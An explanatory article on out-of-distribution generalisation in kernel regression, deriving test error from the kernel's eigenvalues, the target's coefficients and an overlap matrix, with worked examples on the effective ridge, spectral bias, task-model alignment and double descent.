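# Out-of-distribution generalisation in kernel regression: how the kernel's spectrum and the target function determine error under distribution shift

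## Kernel regression, eigenfunctions and distribution shift

Kernel regression estimates a function from examples. It predicts the label of a new input by measuring the input's similarity to every training input and taking a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights computed from the training labels. Statisticians and engineers use it as a practical method, and deep learning theorists study it because it also describes very wide neural networks trained in a particular way.

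Out-of-distribution generalisation is the performance of a fitted model on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. Most theory on the subject consists of worst-case bounds. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) uses methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average error of kernel regression. In this formula, the error depends on how the kernel splits into independent patterns under the training distribution, how much of each pattern the true function contains, and how those patterns behave on the test inputs.

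### The fitted function and the ridge

The P training inputs x₁, …, x_P come independently from a training distribution p. Each label is the value f̄(x) of an unknown target function plus label noise with mean zero and variance ε².

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by the bandwidth h. A kernel must be symmetric and also positive definite, meaning that for any inputs x_i and real numbers c_i, the sum of c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never negative. The inputs need not be vectors. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) lists kernels for text, graphs and molecules.

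Kernel regression predicts

f(x) = k(x)(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here K without arguments is the P × P matrix of similarities between training inputs, k(x) is the row of similarities between x and each training input, y is the column of labels, and I is the identity matrix. The ridge λ ≥ 0 is a penalty that the user chooses.

For example, suppose two training points have labels 1 and 0, and each has similarity 1 to itself and ½ to the other. With λ = 0, the weights (K + λI)⁻¹y are 4/3 and −2/3, and the fitted function passes through both labels. The second weight is negative because it has to cancel the first point's contribution to the prediction at the second point, where the label is 0. With λ = ½, the weights shrink to 3/4 and −1/4, and the predictions become 0.625 and 0.125. The ridge makes the weights smaller but fits the training labels less closely, which is worthwhile when the labels are noisy.

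The same solution minimises ½ Σ(f(x_μ) − y_μ)² + ½λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ measures the size and roughness of f. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the function of smallest norm that fits every label exactly. Kernel regression gives the same predictions as Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that treats the target as a random function with covariance K, provided that the ridge λ equals the assumed noise variance. Conventions for λ vary, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their formula has the sample size times λ in place of λ. Canatar and colleagues omit the ½ in front of the penalty in their opening equation but use the version given here in their derivation.

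Each kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains every weighted sum of the functions K(·, x_i), for any points x_i, and the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights α_i, the squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs. In the two-point example, the fitted function's squared norm falls from 1.33 without a ridge to 0.44 with λ = ½. A function has a small norm when its values are small and it varies smoothly, in a sense that depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only infinitely differentiable functions, while the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/h) on the line requires only a first derivative (in a weak sense) with a finite mean square. The space and the norm depend only on the kernel, not on the distribution of the inputs.

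### Eigenfunctions, eigenvalues and target coefficients

The distribution does matter once one asks which functions in the space the method can learn from a limited sample. The tool for answering that is an equation for the functions φ_ρ, numbered by ρ = 1, 2, …:

∫ K(x, x′) φ_ρ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = η_ρ φ_ρ(x)

The left side replaces the value of φ_ρ at x with a sum of its values at other inputs, each weighted by that input's similarity to x and its frequency in training. This smoothing changes the shape of most functions, but it only rescales the equation's solutions, called eigenfunctions, by a factor η_ρ called the eigenvalue. Smoothing largely preserves a pattern that takes similar values at similar inputs, so its eigenvalue is large, an intuition given in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021). A pattern that oscillates between neighbouring inputs mostly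 cancels out. An eigenfunction is also called a mode, and its eigenvalue is the mode's strength.

By convention, the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest, and each eigenfunction has a mean square of 1 under p. The average of φ_ρ(x)φ_σ(x) under p is zero when ρ ≠ σ. By Mercer's theorem, K(x, x′) = Σ_ρ η_ρ φ_ρ(x) φ_ρ(x′).

The target function expands in the same eigenfunctions, f̄(x) = Σ a_ρ φ_ρ(x), where the coefficient a_ρ is the average of f̄(x)φ_ρ(x) under the training distribution p. The squared coefficients add up to the target's mean square under p, called its power. For a function in the kernel's space, the squared norm is Σ a_ρ²/η_ρ, where η_ρ is the eigenvalue of φ_ρ. One unit of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.01 therefore incurs a hundred times the penalty of one unit with eigenvalue 1. This causes spectral bias, the tendency to learn eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues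 from fewer samples.

The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on p as well as on K, because p appears inside the integral, so the same kernel has a different decomposition under a different distribution. Williams and Seeger (2000) drew attention to this in *The Effect of the Input Density Distribution on Kernel-Based Classifiers*. They also showed that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a sample's similarity matrix approach those of the integral equation as the sample grows, which makes the theory usable on real data.

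The linear kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′/D, for inputs with D components and mean zero, makes the dependence explicit. Its eigenfunctions are the principal components of the training data, meaning the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary, from the most variable to the least. If the inputs have variance σ_ρ² along the unit vector u_ρ, then φ_ρ(x) = u_ρ·x/σ_ρ and η_ρ = σ_ρ²/D. Consider the target x₁ + x₂ in two dimensions under two training distributions:

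| | Variances 4 and 1, no correlation | Variances 2.5 each, covariance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenfunctions | x₁/2 and x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/(2√2) and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 |
| Eigenvalues | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Target coefficients | 2 and 1 | 2√2 and 0 |
| Share of power in the leading mode | 80% | 100% |
| Squared norm of the target | 4 | 4 |

Both columns have the same kernel, target and eigenvalues. With correlated inputs, the whole target lies in the mode that is easiest to learn, but with uncorrelated inputs, a fifth of its power lies in the harder mode. The squared norm is the same in both cases because the kernel alone defines the norm.

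Nonlinear kernels behave similarly, though their eigenfunctions are rarely as easy to write down. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximated the eigenfunctions of common rotation-invariant kernels on image datasets such as ImageNet. These eigenfunctions resemble Hermite polynomials of the data, which are mutually uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution.

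Kanagawa and colleagues consider a periodic kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, K(x, x′) = 1 + 2 Σ m^(−2s) cos(2πm(x − x′)), where the sum is over positive whole numbers m and s controls smoothness. When the inputs are uniformly distributed, the eigenfunctions are the constant function and the sine and cosine waves with m full cycles, and each wave has eigenvalue m^(−2s). For s = 1, the waves with one, two and three cycles have eigenvalues 1, 1/4 and 1/9. For s = 2, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/16 and 1/81, so the kernel penalises rapid oscillation much more heavily.

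These clean waves depend on inputs that fill the interval evenly. Canatar and colleagues studied a kernel with a finite number of waves, Σ cos(kπ(x − x′)) for k from 1 to N, on training inputs uniform between −a and a. As the range narrowed, some eigenvalues fell effectively to zero. The case N = 1 can be solved by hand. Its two eigenfunctions are proportional to cos πx and sin πx, and their eigenvalues are the mean squares of those two functions over the training range. For a = 1 both eigenvalues are 0.5. For a = 0.1 they are about 0.968 and 0.032, because when x is near 0 the cosine is close to 1 and the sine is close to 0. Training data from the narrow range therefore contain little information about how much sine the target includes. Over test inputs spread from −1 to 1, the sine has a mean square of 0.5, so an error in its coefficient adds much more to the error there than over the training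 range. The overlap matrix O captures this change because its entries are the averages of φ_ρ(x)φ_σ(x) over the test distribution.

Mercer's theorem guarantees that the sum over modes equals the kernel only in regions where p puts some probability. The average that defines a_ρ does not depend on the target's values in regions that training inputs never reach, so two targets that agree on the training range but differ beyond it have the same coefficients. Predicting the error beyond that range therefore requires the further assumption that the same expansion of the target still holds there.

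### Test error and two kinds of shift

Let p̃ be the test distribution, from which the test inputs come. The error of one fitted function is the average of (f(x) − f̄(x))² over p̃. It varies with the training sample that happened to arise, so the theory takes a second average over all training sets of size P:

E_g = average over training sets of ∫ p̃(x) (f(x) − f̄(x))² dx

This measure of typical performance compares the prediction with the noise-free target. The training distribution shapes the fitted function, while the test distribution only determines how much each region counts in the average. A shift can therefore lower the error as well as raise it. Suppose a fitted function has a squared error of 0.01 in one region and 0.25 in another. Its test error is 0.13 if the regions are equally common, 0.226 if nine in ten test inputs come from the worse region, and 0.034 if nine in ten come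 from the better one.

A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a household might use data from October to predict its daily heating use from the outdoor temperature. In January, cold days are more common, but a day at five degrees still needs as much heating as before. A concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. If the household insulates its roof, a day at five degrees needs less heating, even if the distribution of temperatures stays the same.

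The main theory concerns covariate shift. Canatar and colleagues use the same target f̄ to generate the training labels and to score the predictions, and only the input distribution differs between training and test. A concept shift would add the difference between the old and new targets to the prediction error before it is squared, and more training data labelled with the old target cannot reduce that difference.

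The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout, but notation varies between papers. Some papers write the target with coefficients w̄_ρ, which are related to the coefficients a_ρ used here by a_ρ = √η_ρ w̄_ρ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(x, x′) | kernel |
| p, p̃ | training distribution, test distribution |
| P, ε² | sample size, label noise |
| φ_ρ, η_ρ | eigenfunction and eigenvalue under p |
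| a_ρ | target coefficient under p |
| C(ρ) | cumulative power: the share of the target's power in its first ρ modes, a measure of task-model alignment |
| λ, κ | ridge, and effective ridge: the larger penalty that results once the finite sample and the unlearned modes count |
| O | overlap matrix, equal to the identity when there is no shift |
| γ, γ′ | quantities that set the variance of the fit under p and under p̃ |

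### Why very wide networks reduce to kernel regression

A neural network computes an output f(x) from an input and a large set of parameters θ_i. Gradient descent on the squared error changes every parameter a little at each step, and the effect on the output at x follows from the chain rule, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows in three lines. The output at x moves by a sum over the training examples, in which the current error on example x_μ has the weight

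K(x, x_μ) = Σ_i (∂f(x)/∂θ_i)(∂f(x_μ)/∂θ_i)

This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same parameter changes affect the outputs at both. In an ordinary network, the NTK depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, with the standard scaling of the parameters, each parameter barely moves, and the kernel becomes a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random start. If the network's output starts at zero, training to zero error then gives the kernel regression formula with λ approaching 0. If training adjusts only the last layer, the formula still applies with another kernel, the neural network Gaussian process kernel, as Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) note in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Simon reports that the infinite-width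 predictions usually become accurate at widths in the hundreds.

The correspondence covers only one training regime, often called the lazy regime. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a network in this regime as a fixed feature extractor. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) stress in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks in practice often operate far from this limit. Their internal features, and therefore the effective kernel, change towards the target during training, a process known as feature learning. Even an infinitely wide network can learn features if the scale of its initial parameters and its learning rate allow it. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* says of a fixed kernel as an account of modern networks, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Canatar and colleagues limit their claims about neural networks to the kernel regime.

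## How the spectrum and the target set the error without a shift

When the test inputs come from the training distribution, the overlap matrix O is the identity, and the formula that Canatar and colleagues derived for shifted inputs reduces to an older one. It gives the average test error from the eigenvalues, the target coefficients, the sample size, the ridge and the label noise:

κ = λ + κ Σ η_ρ/(Pη_ρ + κ)

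γ = Σ Pη_ρ²/(Pη_ρ + κ)²

E_g = [κ² Σ a_ρ²/(Pη_ρ + κ)² + γε²] / (1 − γ)

Each sum runs over all the modes. The effective ridge κ appears on both sides of the first equation, so it usually has to be found numerically. Once κ is known, γ and the error can be calculated directly.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) traces the formula to Peter Sollich, who derived it in 2001 for Gaussian process regression. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and applied it to the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues reached a matching result the same year using random matrix theory. Simon and colleagues' derivation needs only linear algebra and one approximation, and the argument below follows its main steps. Their κ is the κ used here divided by P, and their test error is larger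 by ε² because it includes noise in the test labels.

### The learned fraction

Suppose the labels have no noise and the target is a single eigenfunction φ_ρ. The fitted function then contains some fraction of φ_ρ, plus unwanted amounts of other eigenfunctions. Let v be the column of values that φ_ρ takes at the P training inputs, and let M be the matrix K + λI without the part η_ρvvᵀ that comes from mode ρ. The kernel regression formula gives

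recovered fraction of φ_ρ = η_ρs/(1 + η_ρs), where s = vᵀM⁻¹v

The number s depends on the training sample. The approximation is to treat the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs as independent Gaussian random numbers. In a large sample, s then barely varies between samples or between modes, and it is close to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (K + λI)⁻¹. Writing s as P/κ gives the learned fraction

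L_ρ = Pη_ρ/(Pη_ρ + κ)

The unwanted amounts of other eigenfunctions average out over training sets, so the average fitted function is Σ L_ρ a_ρ φ_ρ.

The sum of the recovered fractions over all modes determines κ. This sum is exactly the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which equals P minus λ times the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹. Without a ridge, if K is invertible, the sum is exactly P for any kernel and training sample. With a ridge, it is smaller, about P(1 − λ/κ). Setting the sum of the L_ρ equal to P(1 − λ/κ) and rearranging gives the equation for κ.

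Simon and colleagues illustrated the rule on a circle of ten points, where a kernel has ten eigenfunctions. They used each eigenfunction in turn as the target, with the same training points, and measured the fraction of it that the model recovered. The ten fractions added up to exactly the number of training points for kernel regression, and to approximately that number for wide neural networks.

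The rule shows that a whole class of kernels cannot learn some functions from a small share of the possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are strings of 21 bits and the target is the parity function, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones is even or odd. For any rotation-invariant kernel, parity has the smallest learned fraction in a set of 2²⁰ eigenfunctions. These fractions sum to at most P, the number of training examples, so the fraction for parity is at most P/2²⁰. Since a learned fraction L leaves an error of at least (1 − L)², reaching an error of 0.25 requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

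### Why the effective ridge exceeds λ

The equation for κ is easier to interpret in the form

κ = λ + Σ η_ρ(1 − L_ρ)

The effective ridge κ is the chosen ridge λ plus the sum of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the fraction of its mode that remains unlearned. The extra amount comes from the many weak modes. Their contributions to the similarity K(x, x′) between two different training inputs vary in sign and mostly cancel, but their contributions to K(x, x) are all positive. Together they add a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of K, as λI does, so regression without a ridge can still behave as if it had one. With no data, κ equals λ plus the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it falls towards λ as the sample grows.

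For example, suppose a kernel has 50 strong modes with eigenvalue 0.09, 50 middle modes with eigenvalue 0.01 and 300 weak modes with eigenvalue 1/900, and let P = 100. With λ = 0, κ = 1. The strong modes contribute 0.45 to this value, the middle modes 0.25 and the weak modes 0.30. Raising λ to 0.53 raises κ to 2. The table gives the learned fractions and the error for a noise-free target of power 1 that lies entirely in one group of modes. The last row gives the error from label noise of variance 1.

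| | Learned fraction, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 0 | Learned fraction, λ = 0.53 | Error, λ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong modes (0.09) | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.82 | 0.055 |
| Middle modes (0.01) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Weak modes (1/900) | 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| Label noise | – | 1.27 | – | 0.66 |

In the λ = 0 column, the learned fractions add up to 45 + 25 + 30 = 100, the sample size. One more example raises each learned fraction in proportion to L_ρ(1 − L_ρ), so modes that are about half learned gain the most.

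Simon and colleagues used the effective ridge to explain the "deep bootstrap", a pattern Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020. In this pattern, networks trained for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes have almost the same test error until the network with the smaller dataset starts to fit its data completely. Stopping gradient descent after time τ has nearly the same effect as a ridge of λ = P/τ. Early in training, this ridge is so large that κ ≈ λ, and the learned fraction becomes τη_ρ/(τη_ρ + 1), which does not depend on P. Later, κ stops falling at its ridgeless value, and only more data can lower the error. Simon and colleagues found the same pattern in kernel regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the transition close to the predicted point.

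### Bias, variance and γ

The error has two parts. Bias is the error of the average fitted function. It comes from the unlearned part of each coefficient:

B = Σ (1 − L_ρ)² a_ρ² = κ² Σ a_ρ²/(Pη_ρ + κ)²

Variance measures how much the fitted function changes from one training set to another, and it equals (B + ε²)γ/(1 − γ). Adding this to the bias gives the error formula. There is variance even when the labels have no noise, because a limited sample cannot fully separate the modes, so some of the unlearned part of the target ends up in the wrong coefficients.

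In terms of the learned fractions, γ = Σ L_ρ²/P. Without a ridge, the fractions add up to P, and γ is close to 1 only if modes with fractions near 1 make up nearly all of that total. This happens when the eigenvalues drop sharply after about the P-th mode, and it makes the factor 1/(1 − γ) very large. If many modes have small fractions, γ is much lower. In the table, the ridge reduces γ from 0.56 to 0.40, which halves the error from noise but leaves more of the strong and middle modes unlearned. Whether the ridge reduces the total error depends on where the target's power lies and how noisy the labels are.

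Bias always falls as P grows, but variance can rise. Any increase in the error with more data must therefore come from variance.

### Spectral bias and task-model alignment

Let E_ρ be the error for a noise-free target that consists of φ_ρ alone:

E_ρ = (1 − L_ρ)²/(1 − γ)

Modes with larger eigenvalues have smaller errors, because all modes have the same γ and a larger eigenvalue means a larger learned fraction. This ordering is the precise form of spectral bias. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment*, Canatar and colleagues also proved that the ratio of a strong mode's error to a weak mode's error keeps shrinking as P grows.

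For a general noise-free target, the error divided by the target's total power is the average of the E_ρ, weighted by each mode's share of the power. Canatar and colleagues describe these shares with the cumulative power

C(ρ) = (a₁² + … + a_ρ²)/(total power)

If one target has a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ, moving some of the second target's power from later modes to earlier ones produces the first. Earlier modes have smaller errors at every sample size, so each move lowers the normalised error.

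The condition "at every ρ" matters because, without it, which target has the lower error can depend on the number of examples. For the example kernel without a ridge, suppose target A has 80% of its power in the strong modes and 20% in the weak ones, while target B has 50% in the strong modes, 40% in the middle ones and 10% in the weak ones. Then C is higher for A after 50 modes (0.8 against 0.5) but higher for B after 100 (0.9 against 0.8). With 100 examples, A has the lower error, 0.39 against 0.42. With 250 examples, the middle modes are mostly learned and the weak modes dominate the error, so B has the lower error, 0.08 against 0.15. An older measure, kernel-target alignment, reduces the match between a kernel and a target to one number, so it cannot show this reversal.

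Comparing two kernels on the same target is harder, because changing the kernel changes the eigenvalues as well as C. Canatar and colleagues point out that C alone does not determine which kernel is better.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* uses a simpler approximation, in which the error is roughly the target's power beyond the first P modes. This treats the first P modes as fully learned and the rest as not learned at all. It is useful for working out how fast the error falls when the eigenvalues and the target's power decay steadily, but it is too coarse for the stepped spectrum above. With 100 examples, it gives 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, which is the wrong order.

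Canatar and colleagues tested the role of alignment on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on the two sets of images, but C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s. The error on that task also fell faster with more data, and the predicted curves closely matched the averages over 50 trials. The proof about C assumes a single input distribution, so it does not strictly apply to two tasks with different images. The full formula still applies because it uses each task's own eigenvalues and coefficients.

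A second test compared MNIST with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a Gaussian kernel. Again the eigenvalues were similar but the cumulative powers were very different, and the theory predicted both learning curves well. These tests show that a kernel's eigenvalues alone can be a poor measure of how hard a task is.

The formula holds for finite networks over a limited range. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, and its error matched the theory until the sample was large enough for the finite width to matter. In one of Simon and colleagues' artificial tasks, the predictions for networks with four hidden layers remained informative down to a width of 50.

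### Why more data can increase the error

The effect of noise is clearest for a kernel with N equal eigenvalues of 1/N. Linear regression on N uncorrelated inputs of equal variance is one example. Let the target have a power of 1, and let α = P/N. Without a ridge and with fewer examples than modes, κ = 1 − α, and both the learned fraction and γ equal α. The error is

E_g = (1 − α) + ε²α/(1 − α) for α < 1

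E_g = ε²/(α − 1) for α > 1

Without noise, the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at P = N, where there are just enough examples to determine all N coefficients. With noise, the error becomes infinite at the same point. The table shows this for N = 100:

| Examples P | No noise, λ = 0 | ε² = 0.2, λ = 0 | ε² = 0.2, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
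| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | 0.36 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At P = N, the fitted function has just enough coefficients to pass through every noisy label. Some combinations of coefficients barely affect the predictions at the training inputs, so fitting a small amount of noise can require very large changes to them. With many more examples than modes, the function can no longer fit all the noise, and the label errors average out. An error curve that falls, rises to a peak and falls again shows double descent.

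A ridge removes the peak by limiting the size of the coefficients. Canatar and colleagues showed that when the target has a power of 1, the best ridge for this kernel is λ = ε² at every sample size. The last column of the table uses that value, and the error falls steadily. A larger ridge would also prevent the peak, but it would slow learning.

Noise-free labels can produce a peak too, if the target includes modes that the kernel cannot express. These modes have an eigenvalue of zero, so their learned fraction is always zero. If such a mode has power a², its contribution to the error is

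a²/(1 − γ) = a² + a²γ/(1 − γ)

The term a² is a permanent error because the fitted function never contains this mode. The other term equals the error that label noise of variance a² would add. At the training inputs, the missing mode shifts the labels in a way that is uncorrelated with every function the kernel can express, so it affects the fit as noise would. Canatar and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a linear target on 960 inputs and a kernel with zero eigenvalues for 160 of them. The learning curve had a double-descent peak even though the labels contained no noise.

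Weak modes can act as noise in the same way until the sample is large enough to learn them. On a high-dimensional sphere, the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. In 100 dimensions there are 100 of degree one and 5,049 of degree two. With a few hundred examples, regression learns the linear part of the target much as it would with the equal-eigenvalue kernel for N = 100. The higher-degree parts of the target add to the noise, and the higher-degree eigenvalues add to the ridge. The same happens for the quadratic part once there are several thousand examples. The error can peak at each stage, so one learning curve may rise and fall several times. Canatar and colleagues found that a kernel whose eigenvalues decay quickly is more prone to these peaks, because the remaining modes add less to the effective ridge.

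Real images have no such neat groups, but label noise has a similar effect. When Canatar and colleagues added noise of variance 0.5 to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels, the error of the Gaussian kernel rose to a peak before falling. They measured bias and variance separately over repeated trials. Bias fell throughout, and variance alone produced the peak, as the formula predicts.

Simon and colleagues identified another way for data to hurt, which requires neither noise nor a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. For a target made of a single mode, the error rises from the very first examples if

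η_ρ < Σ η²/(2(Σ η + λ))

where the sums run over all the modes. With few examples, the regression attributes the labels of a weak mode to stronger modes that happen to resemble it at the training inputs. In the example kernel without a ridge, the threshold is about 0.038, so the middle modes are below it. A target in the middle modes has an error of 1 with no data, 1.30 with 50 examples and 0.57 with 100. For such a target, predicting zero everywhere would be better than fitting a function to 50 examples.

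### Finite samples and weakly aligned targets

The formula describes an average over large random samples. In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) instead analysed a single finite training set. They examined how far the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its similarity matrix could differ from those of an ideal training set of the same size. From this they derived an upper bound on the error, without assuming Gaussian eigenfunction values. The bound is smaller when the target lies along the leading eigenvectors, when their eigenvalues are large, and when wide gaps separate those eigenvalues from others. The first two conditions agree with the average-case theory.

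The role of gaps is new, but low error does not require wide gaps. The equal-eigenvalue kernel has no gaps, yet without noise it learns its target exactly at P = N. A small gap makes it hard to tell two eigenvectors apart, but this adds little error if the regression learns both equally well.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training error is a poor guide to test error. In one experiment, they used 1,000 MNIST images of 4s and 9s and built artificial targets from the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. A target made from the 3rd and 5th eigenvectors gave nearly perfect predictions on both training and test images. A target made from the 100th and 101st gave almost no training error but large test errors. This is consistent with the average-case theory, in which the mean squared training error is (λ/κ)²(E_g + ε²), so without a ridge it is zero however large the test error is. With a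 positive ridge, dividing the training error by (λ/κ)² would in principle recover the test error. But if λ/κ is 0.01, this multiplies the training error by 10,000, including any part of it caused by departures from the theory's assumptions.

Their findings on the ridge also fit the formula better than their conclusion suggests. In their experiments, a larger ridge increased the error for most eigenvector targets and reduced it only for those along the trailing eigenvectors. The example kernel shows the same pattern, with higher errors in the strong and middle modes and lower errors in the weak ones. They nevertheless conclude that the ridge has little effect on generalisation beyond numerical stability. Their experiments used targets without added noise, but with noisy labels a ridge can greatly reduce the error, as the equal-eigenvalue table shows.

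Liu and colleagues' direct comparison with earlier estimates is a more serious challenge. They measured the test error for targets along successive eigenvectors on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, using 1,000 images and 100 random training sets. The estimates of Jacot and colleagues and of Simon and colleagues were far too low for the trailing eigenvectors. Liu and colleagues' own estimate, based on the gaps between eigenvalues, followed the measured error up to about the 250th eigenvector on MNIST and the 300th on FashionMNIST, and was too high beyond that. The labels people usually want to predict tend to lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, where this problem is smaller. But for targets with much of their power in the trailing eigenvectors, the average-case formula can seriously underestimate the error in samples of this size.

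## How a shift changes the error: the overlap matrix

The matched error formula assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. If they come from a different distribution p̃, the effective ridge κ, the learned fractions L_ρ and the quantity γ stay the same, because the training set alone determines the fitted function. The shift changes only the weight of each error, and a single matrix describes this effect.

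### What the overlap matrix contains

The overlap matrix O has one entry for each pair of eigenfunctions:

O_ρσ = ∫ p̃(x) φ_ρ(x) φ_σ(x) dx

The eigenfunctions are still those of the training distribution p, so O is the identity when there is no shift.

A diagonal entry O_ρρ is the mean square of φ_ρ over the test inputs. If it is 4, the eigenfunction's values are typically twice as large in testing as in training, and an error in its coefficient adds four times as much to the test error. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two eigenfunctions tend to have the same sign on the test inputs, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs.

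For a linear kernel, suppose the inputs have variance σ_ρ² along the principal direction u_ρ in training, and mean zero and variance σ̃_ρ² along the same direction in testing. Then O_ρρ = σ̃_ρ²/σ_ρ², so doubling the standard deviation of the test inputs along u_ρ quadruples O_ρρ. The off-diagonal entries are zero if the test inputs' components along different principal directions are uncorrelated.

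For any coefficient vector c, the number cᵀOc is the mean square of the function Σ c_ρφ_ρ over the test inputs, so O has no negative eigenvalues. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest factor by which the shift can multiply the mean square of any combination of eigenfunctions.

The overlap matrix O also relates the kernel's eigenvalues under the two distributions. Canatar and colleagues show that the kernel's eigenvalues under the test distribution p̃ are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries √(η_ρη_σ) O_ρσ. When O is diagonal, a mode with eigenvalue η_ρ under p has eigenvalue η_ρO_ρρ under p̃.

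### Deriving the shifted error

Let â_ρ be the fitted function's coefficient on φ_ρ. At an input x, the fitted function differs from the target by Σ (â_ρ − a_ρ)φ_ρ(x). Squaring this and averaging over the test inputs turns each product φ_ρφ_σ into an entry of O:

∫ p̃(x)(f(x) − f̄(x))² dx = Σ O_ρσ (â_ρ − a_ρ)(â_σ − a_σ)

The sum runs over all pairs of modes and is exact for any single training set, as long as the target's expansion also holds on the test inputs. Averaging the products over training sets then requires only the mean and covariance of the fitted coefficients.

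The mean of â_ρ is L_ρa_ρ, as in the matched case. The average fitted function therefore falls short of the target's coefficient by the residual

r_ρ = (1 − L_ρ)a_ρ = κa_ρ/(Pη_ρ + κ)

The covariance is zero between different modes, and the variance of each coefficient is

variance of â_ρ = (L_ρ²/P) · (ε² + rᵀr)/(1 − γ)

where rᵀr is the sum of the squared residuals. Canatar and colleagues obtained this covariance with the replica method, and Simon and colleagues obtained it by differentiating the learned fractions with respect to the eigenvalues. Both derivations rely on the Gaussian approximation, so neither is a proof.

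The variance resembles that of an average of P independent measurements with noise variance s, which is s/P. Here s is (ε² + rᵀr)/(1 − γ), which equals the matched test error plus the label noise. The regression also shrinks each coefficient by the factor L_ρ, which multiplies its variance by L_ρ². The target's coefficient a_ρ affects this variance only through its contribution to rᵀr, so if a mode is absent from the target, its learned coefficient still has random error. The covariance between modes is zero because a sampling fluctuation that raises one coefficient is equally likely to raise or lower another.

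The average of (â_ρ − a_ρ)(â_σ − a_σ) is thus r_ρr_σ, plus the variance when ρ and σ are the same mode. Substituting this into the sum gives the shifted error:

E_g = rᵀOr + [γ′/(1 − γ)](ε² + rᵀr)

γ′ = Σ O_ρρ Pη_ρ²/(Pη_ρ + κ)²

The term rᵀOr is the bias, and the rest is the variance. The quantity γ′ is γ with each mode's contribution multiplied by that mode's mean square on the test inputs. Without a shift, γ′ equals γ and the formula reduces to the matched one.

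For a given sample size and ridge, task-model alignment determines r and the shift determines O. A target whose power lies in the leading modes has small residuals, so its bias is small unless the shift greatly amplifies the modes where a residual remains. The variance depends on L_ρ², which is largest for the modes that the regression has learned best, so amplifying a well-learned mode increases the variance.

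### The same result as a change from the matched error

Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper by Canatar and colleagues expresses the shifted error as the matched error E₀ plus a correction:

E_g = E₀ + [(γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ)]ε² + rᵀO′r

O′ = O − [(1 − γ′)/(1 − γ)]I

Substituting E₀ = (γε² + rᵀr)/(1 − γ) shows that the two forms agree. The coefficient of the noise variance ε² becomes (γ + γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ) = γ′/(1 − γ), and the coefficient of rᵀr becomes (1 − (1 − γ′))/(1 − γ), which is also γ′/(1 − γ). The only remaining term is rᵀOr.

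Unlike O, the matrix O′ can have negative eigenvalues. With noise-free labels, the shift lowers the error whenever rᵀO′r is negative. But if γ′ is 1 or more, O′ equals O plus a non-negative multiple of the identity, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The noise term is then positive, because γ is below 1. Such a shift therefore cannot reduce the error for any target at that sample size and ridge.

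O′ mixes bias with variance, which makes it harder to interpret mode by mode than the form that separates them. Amplifying one mode raises γ′, which changes the diagonal entries of O′ for all the other modes.

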